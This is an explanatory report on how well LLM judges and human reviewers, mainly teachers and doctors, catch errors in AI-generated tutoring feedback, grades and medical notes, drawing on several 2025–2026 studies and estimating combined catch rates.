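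A different kind of judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model made with high confidence. Similar training could explain this, as could conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric didn't mention. Algebra software, by contrast, is unlikely to share a language model's errors, because it calculates by fixed rules instead of learning from text.

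### What teachers notice

Teachers often report that they check AI material before pupils see it. In the interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), ten educators had personally noticed a hallucination, and one said "we always double check". But teachers can't report the errors they missed. In *Beyond Text* (2025), some teachers who tried out Claude were surprisingly uncritical of what it produced. Claude's material included an animated chain reaction in which dominoes fell without touching, and charts of generated data, most of which cited no source.

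Records of teachers' edits are more informative. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 drafts of feedback on students' short written answers. The 117 teachers, many of them in Brazil, could send, edit or rewrite each draft. They sent 77.8% unchanged, slightly more than the share Eedi's tutors approved. About half the teachers never edited a draft, while the tenth who edited most often changed roughly two-thirds or more of theirs.

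Most edits shortened the feedback, from an average of 48 words to 41, but some corrected its judgement of the learner's answer. One teacher replaced congratulations on a correct answer with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer."

The high approval rate could reflect good drafts rather than careless review. The teacher marked the student's answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the model wrote anything, so the model didn't have to work that out. Some teachers also saw only a few drafts, which may all have been good. However, Borchers and colleagues did not count the errors in the drafts, and they point out that teachers may have approved some because they were short of time.

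The strongest experiment on teachers tested whether they notice wrong grades, not wrong explanations. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or an AI system, then asked teachers for their own grade. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' grades were from the fair one.

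| Proposed grade | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The AI label increased the remaining error on harsh grades by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. It had no detectable effect on lenient grades, though that estimate is less precise. The effect on harsh grades was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

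The proposed grade may have mattered more than its label. That grade was always three points off, and teachers' own grades were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, even though they had the list of right and wrong answers. Every group saw a proposed grade, so some of this error may reflect how teachers normally grade.

Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss such visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle flaws in AI-written teaching material. This claim is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Choosing a grade between 2 and 5 is a matter of degree, whereas a teacher who recognises a false statement can delete it.

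### Experience, time and attention

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for children, told Education Week (2025) that novice teachers may lack the experience to detect problems in the output of AI teaching assistants. In the Greek experiment, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with teaching experience. This result is compatible with Torney's claim, because the Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers and so needed little experience to find the fair grade.

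*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* provides a small example from medicine. Six doctors edited a draft note that described a splint and dressing the patient had never received. Five removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. One error reviewed by six doctors is too little evidence to establish a pattern, but the result fits Torney's concern.

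Careful review can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors have an advantage over many reviewers of tutoring because they have usually just spoken to the patient. They may also take longer over each draft. In a simulation, editing one note averaged 4.5 minutes, while a tutor handling chats at Eedi's full speed would have about 11 seconds per draft.

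According to the same review, omissions are particularly hard to notice because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there. A tutor that accepts x = 3 as the full answer to x² = 9 makes this kind of error, and a hurried teacher could easily approve the reply without thinking of −3.

A reviewer's attention may also fade when nearly every draft is good. Eedi's tutors noticed an error in about one of every 720 drafts, which is roughly one every two hours for a tutor working at full speed. None of these studies tested whether teachers become careless when errors are this rare. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment says that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". A company could test it by adding known errors to practice chats at different rates and counting how many its tutors stop.

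Reminding reviewers that AI can be wrong might help somewhat. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned of this later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. But the participants weren't teachers, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

### Automatic and human reviewers by type of error

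The available results come from different tasks, so they can't establish whether automatic or human reviewers are better overall, but they give some idea of where each is weak.

| Type of error | Automatic reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Tend to miss falsehoods that the writer and judge share | Need to know the subject; no catch rate for teachers |
| Wrong solution step | Algebra software is reliable where it applies; Khan Academy's judge misses 41% of mathematical errors | Engineering students rejected 92% of wrong physics solutions when asked to check them |
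| Outdated statement | Caught 13 to 23 of 24 from both texts, but 0 to 9 with an incomplete record | No catch rate for teachers |
| Misdiagnosis | About 4.3 false alarms for each real case of faulty reasoning behind a right answer | Greek teachers only partly corrected wrong grades |
| Agreement with the learner's mistake | Need the earlier conversation, and often disagree even with it | No catch rate for teachers |

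Using both automatic and human reviewers helps most when they miss different errors. Suppose an automatic judge catches 59% of errors, as Khan Academy's does, and a teacher catches 50% (an illustrative figure). If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.41 × 0.50, or about 80%. If the teacher catches only errors that the judge also catches, the total stays at 59%.

Reviewers should be less likely to miss the same errors if they are given different evidence. An automatic judge could compare the draft with current documentation, while the teacher compares it with the student's work and what the class has been taught. The teacher should probably read the draft before seeing the judge's verdict, because the Greek teachers kept their grades close to a wrong proposed grade even when they could see which answers were right.
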